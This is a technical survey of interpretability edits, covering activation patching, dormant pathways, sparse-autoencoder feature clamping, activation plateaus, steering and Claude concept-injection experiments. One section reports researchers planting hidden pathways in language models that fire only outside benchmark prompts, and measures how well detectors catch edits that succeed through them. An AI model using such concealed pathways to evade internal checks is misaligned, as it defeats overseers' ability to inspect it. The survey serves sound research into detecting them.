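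As a further check, they move the edited state to the nearest point on the line between the two natural A states. The decision no longer changes, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused the effect. But both edited states project onto the exact midpoint, the class A mean, where s = 0. Every other point on the line gives a positive score. The check therefore fails because the network does not assign the class A mean to class A, and it would fail for any state that projects there.

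The two cases also leave different traces. In case 1, a later layer could detect the edit perfectly by checking whether u₃ is above zero. Grant and colleagues do not test whether a model uses such a trace, and ordinary training doesn't directly train a model to do so, since the unit never fires on natural inputs. In case 2, the three units have exactly the same values as in the first natural A state, so a later layer that receives only those units cannot detect the edit. The original activation is still off-distribution, because its fourth coordinate is 0.5 and natural states have only 0 or 1 there. In a transformer, later layers would usually receive that activation too, through the residual stream.

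### Effects that depend on context

An edit can also appear harmless until the context changes. Grant and colleagues call these dormant behavioural changes. They extend the network with a context value c, which comes from elsewhere in the model, and a third class, C:

score A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

score B = 0.25

score C = u₃ + c − 1

The network answers with the highest-scoring class and chooses A if A and B tie. After the edit in case 1, u₃ = 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The network answers A, as the researcher intended, until c passes 0.75, and then it switches to C. Without the edit, the class B state gives C a score of c − 1, so the network switches to C at c = 1.25. When c is between 0.75 and 1.25, the edit makes the network answer C, which is neither the original class, B, nor the intended class, A. (Grant and colleagues describe a narrower window, from 0.75 to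 1.) In case 2 the threshold stays at 1.25, so there is no dormant change.

A researcher who tested only contexts with c below 0.75 would report a clean success. Ruling out dormant changes would require testing every possible context, which Grant and colleagues consider infeasible. They recommend reporting any divergence outside the null-space and testing how much an edit's effects depend on context.

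### The dispute over dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) began the debate over hidden pathways in language models with *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They argued that a patch can work by combining two directions, neither of which normally transmits the information. They combine a disconnected direction, which differs between the two prompts but has no effect on the output, with a dormant direction, which could affect the output but does not normally vary between prompts.

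Their toy network turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x. The component h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ transmits the input. Patching the combined direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives the state (3, 2, 1) and the output 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch leaves h₃ unchanged, but the difference between the runs in h₁ pushes h₂, which is always zero on natural inputs, to 2. The resulting output can make it look as if the patch found where the network stores its input.

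Makelov and colleagues studied the task with the two names in GPT-2 small. To choose the name that appears only once, the model uses a signal about which position the repeated name occupies. They used DAS to find a direction for this signal in the hidden activation of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream just after it. They then patched each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders. In the table, 100% means that the patch removed the model's average preference for the right name, and higher values mean that it reversed the preference.

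| What they patched | Score gap removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP multiplies its 3,072 hidden values by a matrix that produces 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the MLP's output. Most of the learned MLP direction's effect depended on these dimensions. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues treated a direction as connected to the extent that the three main attention heads for this task could read it, and removing the part they couldn't read made little difference.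 They also found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random matrices, which suggests that DAS can succeed there without a learned mechanism.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the test, the experiments and the word "illusion". Several of these researchers had developed DAS.

Wu and colleagues use the same toy network to argue against the test. The direction (0, 0, 1) reads h₃, which everyone agrees transmits the input, but part of the direction lies in the null-space of the output. When they remove this part and patch along what remains, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. A good direction thus appears to lose 80% of its effect and fail the test.

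This loss occurs because the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), has a length of only 0.45, and using it without rescaling shrinks the edit to a fifth of its proper size. Rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, it gives an output of 5, and nothing is lost. Wu and colleagues wrongly state in a footnote that rescaling would increase the loss for this network. The corrected example doesn't support the other side either, because the supposedly illusory direction has the same remaining part after rescaling and so also passes the test. A network with a single output therefore cannot show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

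Wu and colleagues' broader point still holds. Natural activations can vary in directions that the next layer ignores, and a faithful description of that variation will include some of those directions. So a disconnected part is not enough reason to reject a direction.

Their objections to the experiments vary in strength. They consider flipping 4.2% of answers a null result, given that GPT-2 small gets about 92% of these sentences right. They also note that a change in the score gap can exaggerate small effects. For example, lowering the probability of the right answer from 50.5% to 50.25% removes about half the gap without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often have several components carrying the same signal, so three components with this effect would together reverse the prediction. They also tested the direction on new names and sentence templates,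 which makes simple overfitting less likely.

The criticism of Makelov and colleagues' second experiment is stronger. To study factual recall, they trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues say that such a direction may only make the model return one particular answer, so its success is little evidence of where the model stores facts.

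When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the name task themselves, they got almost the same result. Their edits produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% of the time in the MLP. The two groups mainly disagree about what to call the MLP direction. Wu and colleagues see it as a discovery about distributed representations. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP can equivalently be described as containing two subspaces that both carry the signal but normally cancel, with the patch changing only one. But they find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair for a purpose.

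Patching the whole MLP activation moved the answer slightly the wrong way, so the learned direction is poor evidence that this MLP normally supplies the signal. Whether or not it does, the patch leaves a trace. Before the patch, the MLP's output barely differed between the two name orders along the direction that the relevant heads read. Afterwards it differed strongly, with the sign reversed. Makelov and colleagues describe this state as off-distribution.

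Results from both sides support patching the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the edit at that position. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) patches there and also looks for nearly independent subspaces, so that mixing values from different prompts is less risky.

### How often learned edits use the wrong route

Patching a learned direction sometimes changes the output more than patching the whole state that contains it, as in the residual stream rows above. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. By this approximation, the rest of GPT-2's MLP activation contributed about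 −55 percentage points, which outweighed the 46.7 from the learned direction and left a total of −8.

They attribute most of the excess to the training objective. The usual DAS loss keeps rewarding a larger effect. On a movie review task in a small Qwen model, for example, DAS found a direction that moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Changing only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the input, removed most of the excess across fourteen models. A larger effect is therefore weak evidence that DAS has isolated a concept more cleanly, even when no hidden pathway is involved.

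In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied hidden pathways directly by planting them in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit fires only if its input exceeds the highest value seen on any benchmark prompt, so the models behave normally on those prompts. Switching the units off after an edit shows whether the edit's success depended on them.

They first tested whether an unusual state at the edited site predicts that an edit succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They scored each measure by how often it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so successes through the planted pathways were usually closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Mahalanobis distance gave inconsistent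 results across models and tasks. So did a method from Grant and colleagues, which isolates the off-distribution part of an edit, adds it to natural states, and checks whether the outputs change.

This counts against using distance to sort harmless edits from pernicious ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2. It labels a flagged edit harmless if the effect is below 10% of the original difference between the answers, and pernicious otherwise. Typical distances grow with the number of dimensions, so a threshold of 2 would flag most ordinary activations. The 10% rule would label an edit pernicious even if its strong effect came through the normal mechanism, and it would miss a dormant change because such a change has no effect in the context tested.

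Liu and Chen's own detector reruns the edited pass while forcing each MLP neuron in later layers to stay within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 or higher when the planted pathway drove neurons outside their normal ranges, partly because that is what it was designed to detect. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also compares combinations of neurons did better in most of these cases, but not reliably.

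DAS readily found planted pathways of the more visible kind. On the pronoun task, these pathways supplied most of the decision in 81–100% of its successful edits. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons outside their natural ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the figure was about 30% at the final token when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the main directions for subject–verb agreement. Hidden pathways thus seem uncommon in ordinary patching of these models, at least in the form this detector can identify, but optimisation can exploit them where they exist.

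### Training patches to stay natural

Grant and colleagues try to reduce the problem by adding a penalty to DAS. If an edit should produce a state with value u for one variable and w for another, they collect natural states that have both values and average them. The counterfactual latent loss penalises the distance between the edited state ĥ and this average m:

L = ½‖ĥ − m‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, m)

They first added the penalty to the usual DAS loss, using a Llama-based model on a task about price ranges. When the penalty had a small weight, EMD fell and accuracy held steady.

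They then changed the loss to apply only to the directions that carry the variables, and tested it on its own in a synthetic task. The data had ten classes on a two-dimensional grid, plus 16 dimensions of noise. On classes held out from training, the results were:

| Training loss | Interchange intervention accuracy | EMD along the two grid dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Usual DAS loss | 99.7% | 0.032 |
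| Counterfactual latent loss | 99.88% | 0.007 |

Accuracy was already near its ceiling, so the main gain was a 78% reduction in distance. The new loss also did better when Grant and colleagues trained the directions on one group of classes and tested them on another with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, higher EMD was associated with lower accuracy, and EMD explained 73% of the variance in accuracy.

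The loss requires natural examples with known values for every variable, and their average may be a poor target. In the small network above, the average of the two A states gets a score of zero. Grant and colleagues also acknowledge that the modified loss has been tried only in simple settings and that it penalises harmless and harmful divergence alike. They leave open how to identify harmful divergence for an arbitrary claim. A smaller distance lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but does not rule it out.

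## Editing sparse autoencoder features

Distributed alignment search learns a direction for a variable the researcher has already chosen. An SAE instead learns its features from activations alone, and researchers then work out what each one represents. The features never capture an activation completely, so the result of editing a feature depends on what the edit does with the part they miss.

### The reconstruction error

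Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. The encoder gives each feature a value, and the decoder adds up the feature directions in those amounts:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·h + cᵢ)

ĥ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here wᵢ and cᵢ are learned weights. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most feature values to zero. The three SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ, accounts for the rest. If 35% of the variance is unexplained, the typical length of e is √0.35 ≈ 59% of an activation's typical distance from the mean.

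There are two ways to change feature j from fⱼ to a new value g:

- Replacement: h ← ĥ + (g − fⱼ)dⱼ
- Addition: h ← h + (g − fⱼ)dⱼ

Replacement discards the reconstruction error e = h − ĥ, while addition keeps it. Suppose h = (4, 2, 1), and the SAE has two features that read and write the first and second coordinates, respectively. Then f₁ = 4, f₂ = 2, ĥ = (4, 2, 0) and e = (0, 0, 1).

| Edit | f₁ left at 4 | f₁ set to 6 |
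|---|---|---|
| Replacement | (4, 2, 0) | (6, 2, 0) |
| Addition | (4, 2, 1) | (6, 2, 1) |

Replacing an activation with the autoencoder's edited reconstruction changes the state even when the feature keeps its old value, because the reconstruction omits the error term e. A researcher who compares a replacement edit with an untouched run will therefore attribute the effects of losing e to the feature. The proper control is a run with the unedited reconstruction.

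Addition avoids this problem, but it leaves part of the state unexplained. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes the same trade-off in work by Marks, Rager and colleagues, who feed the error back into the model as a separate component. Their description of the computation is then complete, but the error is hard to interpret. In the extreme case, an SAE with no features would leave the whole state in the error.

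An outside tester can also check the error. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm (its length). A tester with the same SAE could therefore estimate how large the error should be. In the example, re-encoding the replaced state (6, 2, 0) gives an error of zero, whereas the original state had an error of length 1. Real SAEs won't reconstruct their own output perfectly, but an unusually small error would still be a plausible sign of replacement.

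### Clamping a feature beyond its natural range

Researchers clamp a feature by holding it at a fixed value during the forward pass, whatever the encoder computes. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to 10 times the highest value they had observed, and Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. When they clamped a feature for transit infrastructure to 5 times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. The features were inactive in these contexts before the edit, so the clamp raised them from zero.

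Such a clamp also weakens the rest of the activation, because transformer layers rescale the residual stream to a roughly standard length before they process it. Suppose that a feature at its natural maximum adds a vector that is perpendicular to the rest of the activation and a fifth as long. At 10 times the maximum, the added vector is twice as long as the rest, so rescaling leaves the rest at 1/√(1 + 2²) ≈ 45% of the strength it would have without the feature. At the natural maximum, it would keep 98%.

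Templeton and colleagues also clamped features to negative values. When they did this to a feature for errors in code, the model predicted what a faulty program would have produced without the fault. The edit may well show what the direction does, but it uses a value that the feature never takes on any input, because the encoder's ReLU outputs no negative values.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the extreme values make the bridge feature seem more specific to the bridge than it is. Anthropic's own automated scoring rated the median text on which the feature is active as irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that features become less specific at low values, but argue that the largest values matter most for behaviour. Either way, an experiment at 10 times the maximum is weak evidence about what the feature does at its usual values.

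### Features that normally occur together

An edit can still be unnatural when g is moderate. Suppose a bridge feature is active on 1 token in 10,000, and a San Francisco feature accompanies it 98% of the time. Switching on only the bridge feature creates a combination that occurs naturally on about 2 tokens in a million. As with a resampled component that is inconsistent with its neighbours, only a test of the combination would detect anything unusual.

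Larger SAEs may make this worse because they divide concepts more finely. Templeton and colleagues found that one San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE corresponded to two features in the next size up and eleven in the largest. If several of these related features are naturally active together, editing one leaves the others at values that no longer match it.

### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

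In early 2024, Wes Gurnee tested how much the discarded error matters in GPT-2 small. He replaced activations with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did (measured by KL divergence), and he called the errors pathological. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. The gap in the residual stream remained when he edited a single token, so errors adding up across the text could not explain it.

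The random points may have been too lenient a comparison. A random direction spreads its length evenly over all 768 dimensions of the activation, whereas natural activations vary mostly along some of them. If nearly all the variation lay in 50 dimensions, only 6.5% of a random shift's squared length would fall there. Most of the shift would be in directions that later layers probably make little use of.

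Lee and Heimersheim (2024) therefore repeated the analysis with two new baselines in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They shifted activations along the difference between two activations unrelated to the current text, using real activations for one baseline and random ones with the same mean and covariance for the other. Across about 2 million tokens, these shifts generally changed the predictions about as much as the SAE errors did. The match was close at layer 6, but results varied considerably at other layers. The errors thus do roughly as much harm as one would expect from a shift of the same length along directions in which activations normally vary. The differences between layers remain unexplained.

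The revised baseline again shows that a less natural edit can do less harm. A shift spread evenly across directions falls mostly in those where activations naturally vary little, so its Mahalanobis distance is high and an outside test should detect it easily. But it changes the model's predictions less than a more natural shift of the same length.

SAEs trained end to end can similarly produce reconstructions that lie far from the original activation but yield nearly the same output, because researchers train them to preserve the model's predictions rather than the activation itself.

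### Activation plateaus

All these comparisons hold the length of the shift fixed, but the effect of a shift does not grow in proportion to its length. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran GPT-2 small on 10-token pieces of web text. Near the start of the model, they rotated the last token's activation towards random directions while keeping its length constant. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves the activation by 2 sin 20° ≈ 0.68 of its own length. This flat region around a natural state is an activation plateau.

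Heimersheim and Mendel then started from random points instead of real activations and found no comparable plateau. They drew the points from a normal distribution adjusted to resemble real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) repeats the comparison with random points that have the same mean and covariance as real activations. A Mahalanobis test should accept most such points, yet later layers respond to them differently than to real activations. Mahalanobis distance therefore misses some of the structure that makes a state natural for the model.

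Part of the plateau's flatness may come from measuring the effect with KL divergence. Giglemiani and colleagues found that KL divergence gives a step-shaped curve even when they shift the activation right before the model converts it into token scores, where no layer remains that could produce a plateau. They therefore measured how far the final layer's activations moved, and found that the plateau remained but sloped gently.

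Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, extended the work to OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the activations A and B that two prompts produce after the first layer, patched a mixture of them into the run on the first prompt, and measured how far the final activation moved:

h ← A + α(B − A), with α from 0 to 1

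For 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the output typically stayed close to the first prompt's output, changed sharply near the middle, and then stayed close to the second's. The change was sharper in larger models and after more training. In randomly initialised models, the output changed almost linearly, so the architecture alone does not create the plateaus. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma.

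Meaning seems to affect where the boundaries lie. In the smallest Qwen2 model, "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" as the last word were on different plateaus. The output changed gradually between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", which Janiak and colleagues interpret as movement within one region. The contrast was weaker in larger Qwen2 models.

*Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, a report from a 2025 research fellowship, attributes the sharpening mainly to the MLPs. In GPT-2 Large, freezing the MLP outputs at their averages over the whole mixture removed the plateaus, while freezing the attention outputs had little effect. Each further layer between the edit and the measurement made the plateaus flatter and the boundary steeper. The plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without layer normalisation.

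Plateaus make edits harder for later layers to detect. If a small edit stays inside a plateau, each MLP reduces its effect relative to the difference between prompts, so the top layers receive a nearly unedited state. An edit near the end of the model passes through fewer MLPs, so less of it disappears. A large edit may cross the plateau's boundary, and the output may then resemble that of a different natural prompt. As with self-repair after ablation, fixed rules applied to an unusual input are enough to explain this, without the model representing that it was edited.

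It is less clear why training produces plateaus. Heimersheim and Mendel expected plateaus because a model that stores many overlapping features in few dimensions must suppress interference between those features. A commenter on their post replied that any well-behaved model that reads information along particular directions would also show plateaus. Heimersheim agreed that other forms of error correction could account for them.

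### States assembled from features

If natural states were just sums of features, a researcher could build one by choosing features and adding them up. Giglemiani and colleagues tried this in an early layer of GPT-2 small. They encoded a real activation, kept the values of its active features, and assigned those values to other features.

They chose the new features in three ways: at random, by matching how often each feature is active, or by matching both this frequency and the angles between feature directions. Then they moved real activations towards the synthetic ones in 100 steps of length 0.5 and recorded where the final layer changed most steeply. The table compares the results with those for moves towards real activations. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so 0 means they are identical. In the last column, each step covers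 1% of the distance to the target.

| Target of the move | Mean length at steepest change | KS gap from real targets, fixed steps | KS gap, scaled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Features matched on frequency and angle | 21.7 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Features matched on frequency | 24.9 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Features chosen at random | 25.7 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Random point with natural mean and covariance | 26.2 | 0.44 | 0.62 |

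With fixed steps, the most carefully built states came closest to real ones, and Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a real activation is more than a "bag" of features. The scaled steps, which remove the effect of distance, give weaker support for this conclusion. With them, features chosen at random match real targets slightly better than either careful method does, although the paper's text states the opposite.

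The design has another weakness. Moving the original activation x towards a synthetic state x′ follows the direction x′ − x, so it also removes some of x. Lee and Heimersheim found this problem in earlier work by Heimersheim and Mendel, who had reported that the model is more sensitive to moves towards real activations than to moves towards random points. The difference almost vanished when Lee and Heimersheim used directions that did not subtract x, and Heimersheim and Mendel later added a note saying they were less confident in the result.

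A second experiment by Giglemiani and colleagues is more convincing because it starts from the synthetic states. They moved every kind of state towards random points and recorded when the final layer had changed by a fixed amount. Real activations had the flattest plateaus. States matched only on frequency had the steepest, and the most carefully built states had plateaus like those around random points. Reconstruction error explained little of the difference.

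Feature directions from an SAE and values from a real state are therefore not enough to produce the plateau of a natural state. The experiment covers one layer of one small model, and it replaces every active feature. An edit to a single feature leaves the others in place, so it should disturb the relationships between features less. Giglemiani and colleagues leave the effect of features that occur together to future work.

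### Steering that stays close to natural states

Researchers have recently tried to steer models while keeping their activations within the natural distribution. Much of this work describes natural states as lying on a manifold, a curved surface within the space of activations. Steering in a straight line can move the model's state off this surface even if both endpoints lie on it.

Suppose the average activations for the days of the week lay evenly around a circle of radius 1. Tuesday and Friday would be 154° apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them would lie only 0.22 from the center, far from the average for any day. A path around the circle would pass through Wednesday and Thursday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares the two kinds of path on questions such as "What is four days after Monday?",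 with 50 edited states along each path. The model's answer probabilities stayed close to those of unedited runs along the curved paths but moved far from them along the straight ones.

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) uses a score for this, called naturalness energy:

E(γ) = ∫₀¹ d(γ(t), M) dt

Here γ(t) is the model's output distribution at point t on the path, M is the surface fitted to natural outputs, and d is the distance between them. A low score means the outputs remain plausible along the whole path, but the score does not directly measure the activations.

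*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for curved paths when the aim is to make the model's predictions match a chosen numerical distribution. Both experiments use concepts with an obvious order, so a researcher can fit a curve to them. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) takes a more general approach. It trains a diffusion model (the kind of network behind many image generators) on activations and uses it to keep steered activations close to the natural distribution. This is meant to avoid the corrupted activations and less fluent text that other methods can produce.

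It is harder to establish whether keeping activations natural reduces side effects. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models capability loss as a result of leaving the manifold, but it assumes this relationship, so the model's form is not independent evidence for it. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) defines a side effect as a change in a behaviour other than the one the researcher meant to steer. By this definition, better outputs on the weekday task are weak evidence about side effects, because they concern the target behaviour.

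Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, found a source of unwanted behaviour that a distance test could easily miss. They measured how sharply the model's response curves as the steering vector changes, then removed the part of the vector along the sharpest directions. In typical settings, the new vector was less than 3% shorter than the old one and had a cosine similarity above 0.974 with it, so the removed part held at most about 5% of the squared length. Yet curvature along the vector fell by a median factor of 4 across 36 conditions, and by up to 12. Steering along the sharp directions alone pushed behaviour the wrong way in 53–100% of cases.

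### Feature edits and raw steering vectors

An additive feature edit differs from a raw steering vector mainly in the choice of direction. In terms of features, the difference between two activations is

h₁ − h₂ ≈ Σ [fᵢ(h₁) − fᵢ(h₂)]dᵢ

A raw vector averages many differences in activations between two sets of prompts, so it moves features together in roughly the proportions in which they differ between the sets. This is an advantage when the features belong together. But the vector can also include accidental differences between the prompts, which editing a single feature might avoid.

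Lee and Heimersheim make the closest comparison at equal length. They added SAE features that were inactive in the text and compared their effects with those of differences between activations, which resemble raw steering vectors. Whether a feature changed GPT-2's predictions more or less than this baseline depended on the type of SAE and how many features the SAE typically used. Features from SAEs that used fewer had larger effects. All the features had larger effects than evenly spread random directions.

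In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda compared SAE-based edits with ordinary steering vectors in GPT-2 XL. A single anger feature did better than an existing anger vector on at least one measure and no worse on the others. Results for a wedding vector were mixed, and the SAE's reconstruction of that vector steered slightly worse than the original.

These experiments measure effects on output, which are a poor guide to whether an activation is natural. Grant and colleagues measured distance and found that SAE reconstructions diverge from natural activations, but they did not compare feature edits with steering vectors of equal effect. The available evidence therefore gives no reason to treat a feature edit as more natural just because the feature has a clear meaning. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction discards the reconstruction error in addition to changing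 the feature, and clamping a feature at 10 times its maximum pushes it well beyond its observed range. For a moderate additive edit, either the feature edit or a raw vector could be more natural, depending on which other features normally change with the edited one.

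## Concept injection in Claude models

Concept injection tests whether a model's own answers show that it has detected an edit to its activations. In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported the first such experiments on Claude in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He used nine production models, from Claude Haiku 3 to Claude Opus 4.1.

### The protocol

Lindsey made steering vectors for 50 randomly selected words, including "dust", "poetry" and "algorithms". He used the method already described for "ocean", with activations from one layer at the last token before the model's reply:

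v(dust) = h("Tell me about dust.") − mean of h("Tell me about w.") over 100 baseline words w

In the test prompt, a user claims to be a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and says they will do so on half the trials. The user then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"

Lindsey added αv to the residual stream at the layer he had taken v from. The injection began at the line break before the question and continued through the model's answer. He tried strengths α of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread evenly through each model, with 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength.

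If α simply multiplies v, strength 1 adds the difference that the word "dust" makes at the end of "Tell me about dust," and strength 2 adds twice that. The edit is out of context at any strength because the question has nothing to do with dust, and it may also become off-distribution as α grows.

Activations also shift in these directions without an edit. When Lindsey told models to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, their activations became more similar to the aquarium vector. A small injection may therefore resemble a state the model could reach from a different prompt.

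### What counts as success

Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness if its description of an internal state meets four criteria.

| Criterion | Meaning | How the experiment addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct | The model must name the injected concept |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state changed | Lindsey compares runs with and without an injection |
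| Internality | The state influences the description inside the model, not through text it has already written | The model must report the injection before it names the concept, or in the same phrase |
| Metacognitive representation | The model represents a fact about its state before putting it into words | The model must say whether there is an injected thought, not only what it is about |

The experiment gives only indirect evidence on the last criterion. Suppose a researcher edits a model's activations so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin with the stock phrase "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" without having represented anything about its own state. Answering a yes-or-no question takes the model another step, because a tendency to say "love" doesn't by itself produce the answer "yes".

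Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. An answer passed if it was coherent and reported an injected thought before naming the right concept or a closely related one. The order matters because a model that has already written a strange word can infer the injection from its own text. One trial failed under this rule because Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything, and changed its answer only after calling its mental state "my typical amphitheaters" and noticing the odd word.

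The judge's instructions list "I find myself being drawn to the idea of {word}" as an acceptable answer, although it doesn't mention an injection. Some successes may therefore show only that the model said it was drawn to the concept.

### How often Claude reported the injection

At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and Opus 4 performed similarly. Injection strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one.

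With 50 trials, a rate of 20% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. Choosing the best of many combinations of layer and strength also tends to overstate the rate. But the comparison with false positives is conservative, because a success requires both detection and identification, while an unedited run counts as a false positive if the model claims to detect anything. Counting detection alone would give a rate of at least 20%. VentureBeat quotes Lindsey describing the experiments as "kind of on hard mode", partly because the models had never encountered the task in training.

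Opus 4.1 succeeded most often when Lindsey injected the vector about two thirds of the way through its layers. When he injected it later, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injection. One possible reason is that fewer layers remained to turn the edit into a "yes" answer. But he computed the vector at the same layer where he injected it, so the peak could partly reflect where the model represents concepts most clearly.

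A stronger edit didn't always make the model more likely to report it. At low strengths, Opus 4.1 usually denied that anything had happened. At high strengths, the concept dominated the answer. For example, injecting "dust" produced a claim about a speck of dust. At still higher strengths, the text was often garbled. The largest edits would normally be the easiest to detect with an outside test, but they also damage the model's ability to answer.

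In some answers, the model denied detecting an injected thought, but the text still contained a trace of the edit. With "ocean" injected, a reader could guess the concept from one such answer: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Training after pretraining also affected the results. Base models, which have only had pretraining, often reported injections that had not happened, and none had a success rate above its false-positive rate. Some production-model variants trained to avoid refusals also had many false positives. The production models' cautious denials therefore come partly from how Anthropic trained them to answer.

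### Random and negated vectors

If the model reported any sufficiently unnatural state, edits in different directions would be equally likely to be reported when they made the state equally unnatural. Lindsey tested Opus 4.1 with two kinds of vector that have no known meaning.

| Edit | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 reports in 100 trials |
| Concept vector | 2 | About 20% detected and correctly named |
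| Negated concept vector | 4 | About as effective as a concept vector |
| Random vector | Same length as a concept vector at strength 8 | 9 reports in 100 trials |

Random vectors produced no reports until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the length at which concept vectors already worked. Even then, the model reported them less often than concept vectors, although it did not have to name a particular concept. Still, it made 9 reports in 100 trials with random vectors and none in unedited runs. If the edit had no effect, all nine reports would fall in the edited group in only about one in 600 experiments.

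This result counts against the idea that the model just measures how unusual its state is. Suppose activations have 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates, 50 with a standard deviation of 10 and 950 with a standard deviation of 1. A concept vector of length 20 that lies entirely within the 50 high-variance coordinates shifts the state by a Mahalanobis distance of 2. A random vector of the same length spreads over all 1,000 coordinates and shifts the state by about 19.5, or about 78 at four times the length. Real concept vectors won't lie entirely in high-variance directions, but they should lie closer to those directions than random vectors do, because they come from differences between natural activations. An outside test would therefore probably find the random edits much more extreme, yet the model reported them less often.

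The difference has two possible explanations. The model may have a detector that responds mainly to meaningful directions. Or the later layers may respond weakly to random directions in general, as Lee and Heimersheim's results in GPT-2 suggest, so that little of the edit reaches any detector. Matching the vectors by length cannot distinguish between these explanations. A better control would match the vectors by how much they change activations in the later layers or the model's predictions on an unrelated task.

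Negated concept vectors are closer to a fair comparison because they have the same length and lie along the same line:

h ← h − αv

If v points from the average word towards "dust", −v points away from "dust" but not towards any obvious concept. Adding or subtracting v increases the squared Mahalanobis distance by the same amount, averaged over natural states. At strength 4, Opus 4.1 detected negated vectors about as often as ordinary ones. An edit can therefore be detectable without representing a concept that the model can name, although its direction still matters.

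For both random and negated vectors, the words that the model claimed to notice, including "mirror", "water", "home" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made up these descriptions, though it may have genuinely detected an edit. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, later found that open models could detect an edit even when they failed to identify the injected concept.

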